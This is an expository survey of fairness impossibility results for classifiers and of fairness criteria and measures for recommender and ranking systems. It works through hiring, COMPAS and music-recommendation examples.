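Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores that can take any value from 0 to 1. They require calibration within groups and two kinds of balance. People who have the outcome should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who don't. Because balance concerns only averages, it is a weaker condition than equal error rates at every threshold. A score can meet all these conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

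The core of the proof is a pair of straight lines. Call the average score of unqualified applicants *x* and that of qualified applicants *y*. Balance means that *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it, since seven of every ten people who score 0.7 are qualified. In the hiring example, this gives one equation per group:

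Group A: 40*x* + 60*y* = 60

Group B: 70*x* + 30*y* = 30

The lines cross only at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where every unqualified applicant scores 0 and every qualified one scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If the groups had the same base rate, the lines would coincide and there would be many solutions. One is to give every applicant the base rate as a score, which satisfies all the conditions but doesn't help an employer choose between applicants.

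Perfect prediction is possible only if the features determine the outcome, so that no two people with the same features turn out differently. Otherwise, even the best possible model cannot achieve it. The proof applies however the scores are produced, including to a judge's private estimates, and it still holds if the scorer knows each person's group.

### Why any two families conflict

Chouldechova, like Kleinberg and colleagues, shows a conflict between separation (equal error rates) and sufficiency (scores or decisions that mean the same in every group). Matsui Smola and Smola give short proofs that independence (no statistical connection between group and output) also conflicts with each of these criteria if base rates differ between groups.

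When base rates differ between groups, a classifier can satisfy both independence and separation only if it is useless. A group's selection rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where *p* is its base rate. If two groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). In the hiring example, that is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points, the difference between selection rates of 56% and 38%. This difference disappears only if TPR equals FPR, which means a qualified person is no more likely to be selected than an unqualified one.

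Independence and sufficiency can never both hold when base rates differ. The average of a calibrated score in each group is the group's base rate, here 0.6 and 0.3, so the scores cannot have the same distribution in both groups, as independence requires. The same conflict arises with yes-or-no decisions. If the employer selects 56 people from group B, as it does from A, at most 30 of them can be qualified, so PPV in B cannot exceed 53.6%, however good the classifier is.

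This last conflict is weaker for an employer that cares only about the people it selects. Suppose it selects 20 people from each group, all of them qualified. Selection rates are equal and PPV is 100% in both groups, even though the base rates differ. Sufficiency fails only among those rejected, half of whom are qualified in A but one in eight in B. An employer with few places and good information can therefore sometimes achieve both equal selection rates and predictive parity, which is only the half of sufficiency that concerns the people selected.

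### How large must the violations be?

A theorem about exact equality does not settle whether a small compromise would be enough. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly meet their conditions only in situations close to one of their two exceptions. The general form of that result establishes only that the permitted distance from an exception shrinks towards zero as the violations do, so an employer whose base rates are 60% and 30% cannot use it to work out how large a compromise would be needed.

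For independence and separation, Matsui Smola and Smola derive a limit that an employer could use directly:

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

The hiring classifier is exactly at this limit, since 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6. To halve the gap in selection rates while keeping the error rates equal across the two groups, the employer would also have to halve TPR − FPR. It could do so by rejecting a random half of all applicants before applying the classifier to the rest. It would then select 28% of A and 19% of B, but it would find 40% of the qualified people instead of 80%.

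Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, address the conflict between separation and sufficiency. They consider scores that are calibrated for the whole population, though not necessarily within each group, and show that the violations of the two criteria add up to a fixed total:

calibration gaps + error gaps = mean squared error × [P(*G* = A | *Y* = 1) − P(*G* = A | *Y* = 0)]

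Each gap on the left carries more weight when it concerns many people and when both groups are well represented among them. The expression in square brackets is the gap in group membership between outcomes. In the hiring example, A supplies 67% of the qualified applicants and 36% of the unqualified ones, a gap of 0.303. The mean squared error for a yes-or-no classifier comes from treating each decision as a probability. Of the applicants the employer selects, 77% are qualified, and of those it rejects, 17% are. Used as predictions, these figures have a mean squared error of 0.159. The total is therefore 0.159 × 0.303, or 0.048.

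Since the error rates are equal, the whole 0.048 has to come from differences in what a decision means. The gap in PPV contributes 0.026. Among rejected applicants, 27% are qualified in A and 10% in B, which contributes 0.023. (The rounded parts add up to slightly more than the total.)

The proof splits the covariance between group and outcome, a measure of how far the two vary together, in two steps. First, this covariance equals the part that remains among people with the same score (the calibration term) plus the covariance between group and score. The covariance between group and score then equals the part that remains among people with the same outcome (the error term) plus a part that the outcome explains. When the outcome is yes or no, the covariance between group and outcome is the membership gap times the variance of the outcome, and the explained part is the membership gap times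 the variance of the score. The calibration and error terms therefore add up to the membership gap times the difference between those variances. For a calibrated score, that difference is the mean squared error.

The identity implies the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, because the total is zero only when the prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. It also shows that more accurate predictions leave less unfairness to distribute, while a correction that makes predictions worse leaves more. For example, if the employer equalises its selection rates by selecting 47 people from each group, with the random changes described earlier, its predictions get worse and the total rises from 0.048 to 0.059.

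That example also shows a weakness of the identity. Elzayn and Goldin give each violation a plus or minus sign, so violations in opposite directions cancel. With 47 selected from each group, the differences in what a decision means grow to 0.075, but the error rates now favour group B, which counts as −0.016. An applicant harmed by one violation is not helped when another offsets it in the sum. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge this, and present the identity as a description of what is possible rather than a judgement of what is acceptable.

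Applied to ProPublica's counts in the COMPAS dispute, the identity gives a total of 0.026, of which about 0.015 comes from gaps in error rates and 0.012 from differences in what a rating means for each group. So Northpointe's criterion was not fully satisfied either. Among defendants rated low risk, 35% of black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended. But the weights make the two parts look more similar than many people would consider them, because the formula multiplies the gaps in error rates by the difference between the reoffending rates of the two risk categories, 62% and 32%. Unequal error rates therefore count for less when a rating is less predictive, even if a court jails people based on it.

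Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity by training their own models on the COMPAS data. As they added features, predictions improved and the measured total fell, closely following the formula, while the share of each kind of violation changed. They then applied standard software for making classifiers fairer. Methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase another and raise the total. In one series of models, they penalised differences between the groups' average scores among people who reoffended. Stronger penalties reduced those differences but worsened calibration within groups and lowered accuracy.

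### When the outcome is a quantity

Many predictions concern an amount, such as income or length of illness, and the conflict between the criteria may then disappear. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The only feature shows whether a person is in the upper or lower half, so the score is 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome.

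This score is calibrated in both groups, because people who score 0.75 have an average outcome of 0.75 whichever group they belong to. It is also balanced, because two people with the same outcome always have the same score. It meets both criteria even though it is far from perfect and the groups' average outcomes differ, at 0.7 and 0.3. This is possible because the identity for quantities depends on whether the errors correlate with group membership, and no longer on their size. Here the errors within each half cancel out.

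The example depends on a score that jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as the outcome passes the midpoint. If a score's average never changes faster than the outcome does, and one group's share rises steadily with the outcome, it is again impossible to satisfy all the criteria. The same happens if someone converts the numerical outcome back into a yes or no. For example, if a lender with these scores counts any outcome above 0.7 as a success, 78% of the people in the first group who fall short have the higher score, compared with 4% in the second. Most of the decisions that started the debate end in a yes or no, so the counterexample is more useful to designers of forecasts than to courts or banks.

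### Proposed ways around the conflict

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that exact equality is the wrong standard, because practitioners usually accept a difference of a few percentage points. They varied error rates and predictive values in one-point steps and counted by computer the combinations that met a given tolerance. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many solutions when the two groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart, and the most when both were near 50%.

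Even in the hiring example, where base rates are 30 points apart, the employer can keep the two groups within five points of each other on every criterion. It could select 30 qualified and three unqualified people from A, and 16 qualified and two unqualified people from B. The true positive rates are then 50% and 53%, the false positive rates 7.5% and 2.9%, and the predictive values 91% and 89%. This requires a classifier that makes few false positives, and the employer has to turn away about half of the qualified applicants. An unqualified applicant from A is still 2.6 times as likely to be selected as one from B. Than (2026) prefers to measure disparity as a ratio in *No-Free-Fairness* for this reason, since a small absolute gap can be a large relative one when both rates are low.

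Bell and colleagues also derive a formula for a related set of criteria, with overall accuracy in place of PPV. If the base rates differ by *d* and the tolerance is γ, a combination passes when its false positive and false negative rates are within 2γ/*d* of each other. With base rates 20 points apart and a tolerance of five points, three quarters of all combinations pass. These criteria are much easier to satisfy, however, because equal accuracy does not require positive decisions to be correct equally often in both groups.

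Bell and colleagues searched five real datasets for fair selections of different sizes, requiring 30% of each selection to be mistakes. For predicting employment in New York, where base rates for racial groups ranged from 42% to 50%, they found a fair selection at every size. For a Ukrainian mathematics examination, with base rates of 40% among rural pupils and 28% among urban pupils, they found one at sizes from 5% to 90% of the pupils. For the German examination, where the base rates were 27% and 9%, they found none. Base rates tend to differ more between combined groups, such as women of a particular race, so fewer fair selections exist for them.

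These searches prove less than they seem to, because the computer picked people using their true outcomes, which no employer or court has. Bell and colleagues point out that a model making the same selection must exist, since a simple list of the chosen people would count as one. But this does not show that a model given only the features would produce such a selection, which is what matters for people whose outcomes are unknown.

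Another approach applies different criteria at different stages. Elzayn and Goldin credit Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar with showing that a score can be calibrated within groups while the decisions based on it have equal error rates. In the hiring example, suppose the selected applicants from A score 0.857 and the rest 0.273, while in B the selected applicants score 0.632 and the rest 0.097. Each score equals the share of qualified people among the applicants who receive it, so the scores are calibrated within each group. A single threshold of 0.5 for everyone then reproduces the original decisions, with their equal error rates.

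This is consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, because the scores are not balanced. Qualified applicants average 0.74 in group A and 0.52 in group B. Predictive parity still fails, since 86% of those selected from A are qualified, compared with 63% of those selected from B. An employer who sees the scores can take this into account. But someone who learns only that a person was selected, such as a manager in another department, still has a statistical reason to trust those selected from group B less.

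All the results so far treat base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider people who decide how to behave in the light of how an institution will classify them, for example whether to pay their taxes honestly when an algorithm chooses whom to audit. In their model, a person complies with the rules if the cost of doing so is at most

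*r* × (TPR − FPR)

Here *r* is the stakes, or how much better off a person is with a favourable decision than an unfavourable one. The difference in rates is how much complying improves the chance of a favourable decision. An institution can first equalise the error rates between groups, making some decisions at random if necessary, and then adjust the stakes until both groups comply equally often. The groups then have equal base rates as well as equal error rates, so their predictive values are also equal. Penn and Patty prove that some combination of classifier and stakes always achieves this without discouraging anyone from complying.

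Getting groups to comply at the same rate may require the same decision to have different consequences for each group. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, the cost of complying averages 0 in one group and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Suppose the true and false positive rates are 80% and 20% in both groups, and a favourable decision is worth 1 to everyone. Then 73% of the first group and 34% of the second comply. To bring the second group up to 73%, the institution would have to make a favourable decision worth 2.67 to its members, through larger rewards or heavier penalties.

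Equal stakes can work if the share of people whose cost lies below some positive level is the same in both groups, because the institution can then set the stakes so that everyone below that level complies. If the shares match only at a negative level, equal stakes require a scheme that discourages compliance. If one group's costs are higher throughout, as they may well be for a disadvantaged group, equal stakes cannot work. The approach also works only for behaviour that can still change. Penn and Patty exclude medical diagnoses and past criminal records, so a hospital that screens for a disease cannot use it.

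Two groups can also fare differently without any conflict between criteria. Than proves that if outcomes in one group are partly unpredictable, equalising the groups' average error makes the overall error at least as high as the lowest error achievable in that group. Suppose the lowest possible error rates are 20% and 5% in two groups of equal size. Overall error could be as low as 12.5%, but with equal error rates it is at least 20%, because the employer can equalise the rates only by doing worse on the easier group. Than also argues that limited training data causes disparity even when a perfect rule exists. This is plausible for small groups, which give a model little data to learn from, but Than's main theorem on the point is weak. It shows that a ratio of error rates averages at least 1/4 in the worst case, which does not rule out equal treatment, since a ratio of 1 means equality.

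### The Pokémon theorem

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ, no finite list of criteria is both achievable and sufficient to establish that a classifier is fair. They call the result the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all", because there is always another criterion to satisfy. Unlike the earlier theorems, it holds even when base rates are equal.

The proof is geometric. Each criterion on the list compares the average of some function of people's features between the two groups. Matsui Smola and Smola represent the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A classifier satisfies a criterion when the arrow is at right angles to the criterion's direction. If the arrow is at right angles to every direction on the list, then the list leaves out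 the arrow's own direction, and the difference measured along that direction equals the arrow's length. The same argument applies to criteria that compare people with the same outcome, such as equal error rates, if the groups still differ after that restriction.

The theorem assumes two groups whose features have different distributions, and a family of possible criteria rich enough to detect any such difference. The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which treats every difference in the data as potential unfairness. A classifier can therefore violate a criterion unrelated to its decisions. For example, it violates one if applicants in group A live slightly further north on average, even if the employer never looks at an address. A classifier can still satisfy all the criteria if they cover only a limited set of comparisons, and Matsui Smola and Smola note that *d* criteria are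 enough to check every weighted sum of *d* features. Their framework does not cover individual or causal ideas of fairness.

How much a finite list of criteria misses depends on the data. On the COMPAS data, the two most effective criteria left a difference too small to measure. But those criteria were the directions in which defendants' data varied most, and nobody chose them for their moral importance.

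## Which fairness criteria are used for recommender systems?

A bank's classifier usually makes one decision about each applicant, but a hiring website may rank the same candidate in hundreds of searches, so a high place in one list can make up for a low place in another. The site also has to divide employers' limited attention among candidates whose relevance differs between employers. A fairness criterion for recommender systems therefore must specify whose interests count, how to measure attention, and how many lists to add it up over.

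### Users, providers and others

Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, distinguishes the users who receive recommendations, the providers whose items the system recommends, and the platform that runs the system. Sometimes fairness matters on only one side. If a bank recommends its own credit cards, there are no rival providers to treat unfairly, but the bank could steer one group of customers towards worse offers. On Kiva, a website where people make interest-free loans to small entrepreneurs, Burke sees no issue of fairness among the lenders, who are in effect donors, but the local organisations that post the loan requests compete for their money. A rental website has to consider both sides, because it could show minority tenants worse homes than white tenants and could also send the best tenants to white landlords.

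The same people can be users in one setting and providers in another. On a job site, candidates are the providers when employers search for them, but employers are the providers when the site recommends jobs to job-seekers. The distinction between users and providers matters because improving the lists shown to small employers need not make anyone else's lists worse, whereas a candidate can move up a list only if another moves down. Ekstrand and colleagues therefore warn against closing a gap between users by making the lists of well-served users worse.

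Recommendations can also affect people on neither side, such as food delivery drivers, whose work depends on which restaurants the app recommends. But the survey *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that a large majority of papers considered fairness on only one side.

### Fairness among users

The most common user-side criterion is equal recommendation quality. An auditor scores each user's list, averages the scores within each group and compares the averages. A standard score is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit for relevant items near the top:

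DCG = Σ (2^rel(*j*) − 1) / log₂(1 + *j*)

NDCG = DCG / DCG of the best possible order

Here rel(*j*) is the relevance of the item at place *j*, and the sum covers all the places shown. If relevance is 1 or 0, each relevant item adds 1/log₂(1 + *j*). Suppose the hiring website shows each of two employers five candidates, two of whom are relevant. A large employer finds them in first and third place, which gives a DCG of 1.50. The best order would put them first and second, for a DCG of 1.63, so the NDCG is 0.92. A small employer finds its two in fourth and fifth place and gets an NDCG of 0.50. If small employers scored lower on average, the site would fail the criterion.

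Measuring a gap in quality between groups does not identify its cause. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a study in which Mehrotra and others measured satisfaction with a search engine. The engine served older users better than younger ones on every measure, but the difference almost vanished when the researchers compared searches of the same type and difficulty, because younger users had made harder searches. This does not prove that the engine was fair to younger users, but it helps engineers decide what to improve. The method also leaves out searches that have no match in the other group, and those may be the searches on which the engine serves one group worst.

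Quality scores based on clicks can miss unfairness, because people can click only on what they see. Burke gives the example of a site that recommends jobs. If men click more optimistically on well-paid jobs, a system that learns from clicks will show men better-paid jobs than equally qualified women, and both may seem satisfied. An auditor can compare the salaries in the two groups' lists instead. A stricter criterion, which Ekstrand and colleagues credit to Kamishima and Akaho, requires every item to be equally likely to reach each group:

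P(item shown | *G* = A) = P(item shown | *G* = B)

Independence, the idea behind demographic parity, can apply to each item, which means the recommender shows the item to every group of users at the same rate. This criterion suits job adverts better than music, where it would override any real difference in taste between groups.

### Exposure among providers

Singh and Joachims built their provider-side criteria on exposure, which they calculate for item *i* as

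Exposure(*i*) = Σ P(*i* is at place *j*) × *v*(*j*)

where *v*(*j*) is the attention that place *j* receives. The formula uses probabilities because a site can vary the order between searches. In their example of six job applicants, the three men at the top have an average exposure of 0.71 and the three women below them 0.39, although the groups' average relevance is almost the same, at 0.79 and 0.76.

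Singh and Joachims give three rules for dividing exposure between groups, all of which use group averages:

Equal exposure: Exposure(A) = Exposure(B)

Exposure in proportion to relevance: Exposure(A) / Relevance(A) = Exposure(B) / Relevance(B)

Clicks in proportion to relevance: Clicks(A) / Relevance(A) = Clicks(B) / Relevance(B)

If employers click on every relevant candidate they notice, a candidate's expected clicks equal exposure times relevance. No fixed order of the six candidates satisfies any of the rules exactly. Whichever group has first place gets more exposure in total, even if its other two members come last. The site could satisfy each rule by showing some employers the men first and others the women first.

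| Rule | Men, if always first | Women, if always last | Employers who should see the women first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 0.71 | 0.39 | 50% |
| Exposure per unit of relevance | 0.90 | 0.51 | 47% |
| Clicks per unit of relevance | 0.71 | 0.39 | 50% |

The rule about clicks is much closer to equal exposure than to the rule above it, despite sounding like the latter. Dividing a group's clicks by its relevance gives its average exposure, with more weight on its more relevant members. The rule is therefore a ranking version of equal opportunity. An employer should be equally likely to notice a suitable candidate from either group. Singh and Joachims named the two rules that use relevance "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact", which can confuse readers who know the legal meanings.

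In a version of this example with slightly different relevance scores, Singh and Joachims found a mix of rankings that gave equal exposure and lowered DCG by only 0.4%. But equal exposure doesn't depend on relevance, so the same mix would be required if the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and employers would then lose about a fifth of the DCG. Exposure in proportion to relevance would be impossible with those scores, because the men would be about 40 times as relevant as the women but would get only 1.8 times as much exposure even if they were all ranked first.

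A one-sided rule avoids this problem. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* proposed it, and the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) writes it as follows for any two items *a* and *b*:

If Relevance(*a*) ≥ Relevance(*b*), then Exposure(*a*) / Relevance(*a*) ≤ Exposure(*b*) / Relevance(*b*)

One fairness rule for recommender systems prevents a more relevant item from getting more than its proportional share of exposure, but lets a less relevant item exceed its share. A site can always satisfy this rule, if necessary by giving every item the same exposure.

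All the rules that use relevance depend on how trustworthy the relevance scores are. Singh and Joachims point out that the 0.03 gap in relevance could exist because 3% of employers are biased against women. Exposure in proportion to relevance would then pass on a small part of that bias, while equal exposure would not.

Fairness criteria also differ in whether they compare groups' average exposure or their total exposure. Burke suggests an auction in which providers use an artificial currency to bid for places in the lists, and protected providers as a group get half of the currency. If the protected providers are 10 minority-owned businesses out of 100, each gets nine times as much currency as each of the other 90. Requiring equal average exposure would give the 10 businesses together a tenth of the total exposure.

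### Fairness over repeated rankings

Rules for groups can leave large differences between individuals. If 47% of employers see the women first and the rest see the men first, the man with relevance 0.80 has an exposure of 0.73, while the man with 0.78 has only 0.43. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply proportionality to each person or item instead. They accept that no single ranking is likely to achieve it, and add up attention and relevance over a series of rankings. For every item *i*, the ratio

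*A*(*i*) / *R*(*i*)

should be the same, where *A*(*i*) is the total attention the item has received and *R*(*i*) its total relevance. If the attention in each ranking adds up to 1, and so does the relevance, the ratio should be 1. The unfairness so far is then

Σ |*A*(*i*) − *R*(*i*)|

Before each new ranking, their system works out which items have received less attention than they deserve and moves them up. The new order must keep a set share of the original order's DCG. Even if the operator allows no loss of DCG, the system can still rotate items with equal relevance.

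They tested the method on artificial data and on Airbnb listings, using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. In one artificial test, 100 items were equally relevant and the first place received all the attention. With a fixed order, unfairness grew with every ranking. With rotation, it returned to zero after every 100 rankings, when each item had been first once. For the 1,728 listings in Geneva, unfairness came close to zero about once every 1,728 rankings. A host there might therefore wait through more than a thousand searches for a turn at the top, which doesn't help someone who needs bookings this month.

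Biega and colleagues also consider giving everyone equal attention regardless of relevance. They suggest this for a list of election candidates on an information website, or for cases where an operator suspects the relevance scores are biased but cannot confidently correct them.

If attention is added up over all searches, a site that has given a good nurse too little attention in searches for nurses could compensate by showing the nurse to employers who want accountants. The limit on lost quality restrains this but does not rule it out. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, prevent it by considering each kind of request separately. Under their principle of equal expected exposure, items that are equally relevant to a request should receive the same average exposure over repetitions of that request. A fixed order that contains equally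 relevant items always violates this, because one of them has to come first.

The ideal system in their framework chooses at random among all the orders that put more relevant items above less relevant ones. The exposure that item *i* would get from this system is its target, ε\*(*i*). The loss measures how far the actual exposure ε(*i*) is from the target:

Loss = Σ (ε(*i*) − ε\*(*i*))² = Σ ε(*i*)² − 2 Σ ε(*i*) ε\*(*i*) + constant

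If two candidates are equally relevant, and first place receives attention of 1 and second place 0.5, each candidate should get 0.75 on average. A fixed order gives a loss of 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, and alternating the two reduces it to zero. In the expanded formula, the first sum is larger when a few items get most of the exposure, and the second is larger when exposure goes to relevant items. A system that shuffled its whole catalogue at random would do very well on the first sum and very badly on the second.

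Diaz and colleagues also trained ranking models to minimise this loss on data from 10,000 web searches. These models did 3.9% better than models trained only to predict relevance on a combined score for relevance and evenly spread exposure.

The result depends on which candidates count as equally relevant. If an auditor treats each of the six candidates' scores as a separate grade, the target is the men-first order, so that order fully satisfies the principle. If the auditor classes all six as relevant, each should get an exposure of 0.55. Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that their target underexposes groups whose members tend to have lower grades, and suggest choosing a different target in such cases.

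Considering each request separately is also awkward for recommender systems, since hardly any two users want exactly the same thing. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) extends the method with a table of each item's exposure to each user. An auditor can compare each value with a target, which can reveal unfairness that totals would hide. For example, a well-paid job and a badly paid one might get the same total exposure, even though mostly men see the first and mostly women see the second.

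All these criteria need a model of how people read a list, and an item's position alone may not be enough to predict its exposure. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) describes a 2020 competition for search systems whose organisers assumed that a reader may stop after finding a useful document. Under that assumption, a document just below an excellent one gets less exposure than it would below a poor one. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually striking items draw more attention than their position predicts, so a site that balances exposure by position alone may still distribute it unequally.

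### Minimum shares and correct order

Some provider-side criteria simply require each group to have enough places near the top. For a minimum share *p*, the rule is

Members of the group in the top *k* places ≥ *p* × *k*, for every *k*

rounded down to a whole number. If *p* is 50%, the top two must include at least one woman and the top four at least two, so the men-first order fails.

Zehlike and colleagues proposed a statistical version, which Ekstrand and colleagues describe. It treats the top of the list as random draws and rejects the ranking if the group has fewer members there than chance would plausibly produce. If women should fill half the places, the chance of three men in a row is 12.5%. A test that rejects anything with a probability below 10% would therefore accept the men-first order, but would reject it if a fourth man came next. The full method also corrects for testing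 the list at many lengths, which makes it even more lenient, so an auditor can learn little from it about a list of six.

Another version weights each place in the list by the attention it receives and compares the group's share of the total, which is 36% for the women in the example, with a target. The target could be the group's share of all providers, of relevant providers or of society at large. It could also be the group's share of what the user chose in the past, so that someone who mostly reads male authors gets mostly male authors. The choice of target can change whether a list counts as fair. According to Ekstrand and colleagues, women wrote a larger share of the books that users of several book websites had read or rated than of the books in the US Library of Congress catalogue. A list with a share between the two would meet a target based on the catalogue but fall short of one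 based on the users' books.

Minimum shares ignore relevance, so a site can meet them with unsuitable candidates whom no employer will contact. Pairwise fairness has the opposite emphasis. It takes two items, one more relevant than the other, and requires the system to rank them correctly equally often whichever group the more relevant one belongs to:

P(*a* ranks above *b* | *a* is more relevant, *a* in group A) = P(*a* ranks above *b* | *a* is more relevant, *a* in group B)

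The men-first order passes this criterion because it ranks every pair correctly. The criterion would detect a system that underrates women, but not one that turns a tiny difference in relevance into a large difference in attention. It is practical because an auditor can estimate it from a sample of pairs, without data on whole rankings.

### Fairness to the people whom items are about

Some items depict or describe people who are neither users nor providers. The usual example is an image search for "CEO" that returns almost only white men. The photographers may have no complaint, and the women missing from the results may lose nothing directly, but the results reinforce a stereotype. Similar problems can arise when news recommendations neglect rural areas, or when a doctor searches for research on a disease and finds only studies of patients unlike the one being treated.

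Auditors can apply many of the provider-side measures here to the people in the pictures instead of the providers. For image searches about occupations, researchers have compared the share of women in the results with US labour statistics. The main difference is that one skewed list often cannot make up for another. Suppose 30% of chief executives were women, and a search engine showed only women to three users in ten and only men to the rest. The average would be right, but every user would get a false impression. Ekstrand and colleagues therefore suggest considering the worst lists, or the whole range of lists, as well as the average. Such audits also need data on whom each item shows, which is often missing, although catalogues usually record who made the item.

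Even this leaves some people out. Ekstrand and colleagues mention a search page that displayed celebrities as "Famous Cherokee Indians", although most had no documented Cherokee ancestry. The page probably did the celebrities little harm, and the people most affected were the Cherokee, who were not in the pictures.

### How well do the measures work?

Researchers have turned these criteria into many measures, often without testing how the measures behave. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, examined more than 29 of them mathematically and on real and artificial data, and found serious flaws.

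Some fairness measures are undefined in ordinary situations. One gives no result if the catalogue contains an item that isn't relevant to any user. Others can't reach their score for perfect fairness, often because there are more items than places to show them. One of these is the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, which is 0 when all items get equal exposure and approaches 1 when a single item gets all of it. Suppose a music service with 1,000 songs recommends five to each of ten users. At most 50 songs can appear, so even the most equal allocation gives 950 songs no exposure and has a Gini index of 0.95. Anyone who didn't know this would conclude that the service was extremely unfair. Rampisela corrected several measures by rescaling them so that 0 and 1 match the fairest and least fair results possible.

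Other measures make almost all recommendations look fair. Several that combine exposure with relevance stayed near their fairest score even for the most unfair recommendations possible. One exposure measure counts how many different items appear but not how often, so an item shown once counts as much as one shown a million times.

Scores from different fairness measures are hard to compare. Rampisela cites two measures that both run from 0, the fairest, to 1. For the same set of systems, one gave scores between 0 and 0.04 and the other between 0.6 and 1. An auditor using the first measure would call all the systems extremely fair, while an auditor using the second would call them moderately to highly unfair. Some measures also rank different systems as fairest, while others are so similar that there is little point in calculating both. Rampisela concludes that some measures are better suited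 to comparing systems than to judging a single one.

A more basic flaw is that most "individual" fairness measures for recommender systems ignore similarity, although individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues defined it, requires similar treatment for similar people. These measures record only how much exposure or quality varies among all items or users. Among measures for users, Rampisela found just one that took similarity into account, and it compared the items on users' lists instead of how well the lists served them. Two similar users might like the same list unequally or different lists equally well.

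Rampisela proposes a measure that combines similarity and quality:

Unfairness = average over all pairs of users of similarity(*u*, *v*) × |NDCG(*u*) − NDCG(*v*)|

A difference in recommendation quality counts most when two users are very similar and hardly at all when they have little in common. As with the original definition, someone has to decide what makes two users similar.

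## Why can a recommender system not be fair to everyone at once?

Suppose a music service shows one song to each of ten users. For eight of them, artist X's song has a relevance of 1 and artist Y's has a relevance of 0.5. For the other two, these values are reversed. The total relevance is 9 for X and 6 for Y.

| Rule | Users who see X | Users who see Y | Total value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets their favourite | 8 | 2 | 10 |
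| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Equal exposure | 5 | 5 | 8.5 |

The whole loss falls on the eight users who prefer X, because the other two get their favourite under every rule. With equal exposure, three of the eight hear Y instead. If the service picks those three at random each time, each of the eight gets an average value of 0.81, and nobody gets 0.5 every time. But the total is still 8.5, and the two users who prefer Y still lose nothing.

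The service could make the fans of Y share the loss, but the only way to equalise both the artists' exposure and the users' average value is to toss a coin for every user. Each user then gets 0.75 on average, and the total falls to 7.5. This is wasteful because every user is worse off on average than under the random draw, and neither artist gains any exposure.

For classifiers, the main conflicts come from differing base rates, and perfect prediction removes the clash between equal error rates and calibration. The music service's conflict remains even though it predicts everyone's tastes exactly. Equal total relevance may not remove it either. If the eight users who prefer X valued Y at 0.9, and the two who prefer Y valued X at 0.6, both artists would have a total relevance of 9.2, but giving everyone their favourite would still show X four times as often as Y. The conflict arises because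 the service can show each user only one song and most users have the same favourite. If five users preferred each artist, with the original values, all three rules would give the same result.

### When does fairness to providers cost users little?

Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) prove a theorem about this dependence on tastes in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*. They measure a user's result as a share of the value of that user's favourite item, and an item's result as a share of the value it would produce if everyone saw it. Their system first maximises the worst-off item's result, then does the best it can for the worst-off user. The resulting loss to that user is the "price of fairness". When two groups of users have exactly opposite tastes, the price falls as the groups get closer in size. In the music example, the price is 25% if all ten users prefer X, 18% if eight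 do, and zero if five do.

They also built a trial recommender for computer science papers on the preprint site arXiv, and estimated readers' interests from the text of the readers' own earlier papers. In samples of 200 papers and 500 readers, the worst-off reader lost fairly little on average when the system guaranteed the worst-off paper up to about 90% of the best achievable result. Above that level, the loss rose steeply. It was also larger among readers with similar interests, which is consistent with the theorem.

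Both the theorem and the experiment assume that each user sees one item. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, tested longer lists on film ratings, Amazon reviews and artificial data. They guaranteed every item a minimum number of appearances and measured the average value to users. Even the strictest guarantee barely lowered this average when each user saw one item, but lowered it by 15–25% when each user saw ten. The first place in a user's list can often go to a neglected item that suits that user well, but filling nine more places this way means choosing items that suit the user less and less.

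The result for single items is weaker evidence than it looks. The full film data have 943 users and 1,680 films, so if each user is shown one film, some films must go unseen. The highest minimum exposure that can be guaranteed to every film is then zero, which cannot cause any loss. The loss with longer lists is a measured tendency, not a theorem, and Seputis and colleagues assumed that users pay equal attention to every position in a list. They also found that moderate guarantees often increased simulated sales, partly because popular products sold out less quickly. Their simulated gains in the value of sales are less informative, because they assigned higher values to less popular products.

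### Which users pay?

New users may be especially likely to get worse recommendations when a service also tries to be fair to the items it recommends. Suppose half of a service's known users love a folk song and dislike a metal song, the other half feel the reverse, and nobody much likes a third song. The service knows nothing about a new user, so it assumes average tastes and predicts that they will moderately like both the folk song and the metal song. Showing them the third song therefore seems to sacrifice less than showing it to a known fan, even though the new user actually loves one of the other two.

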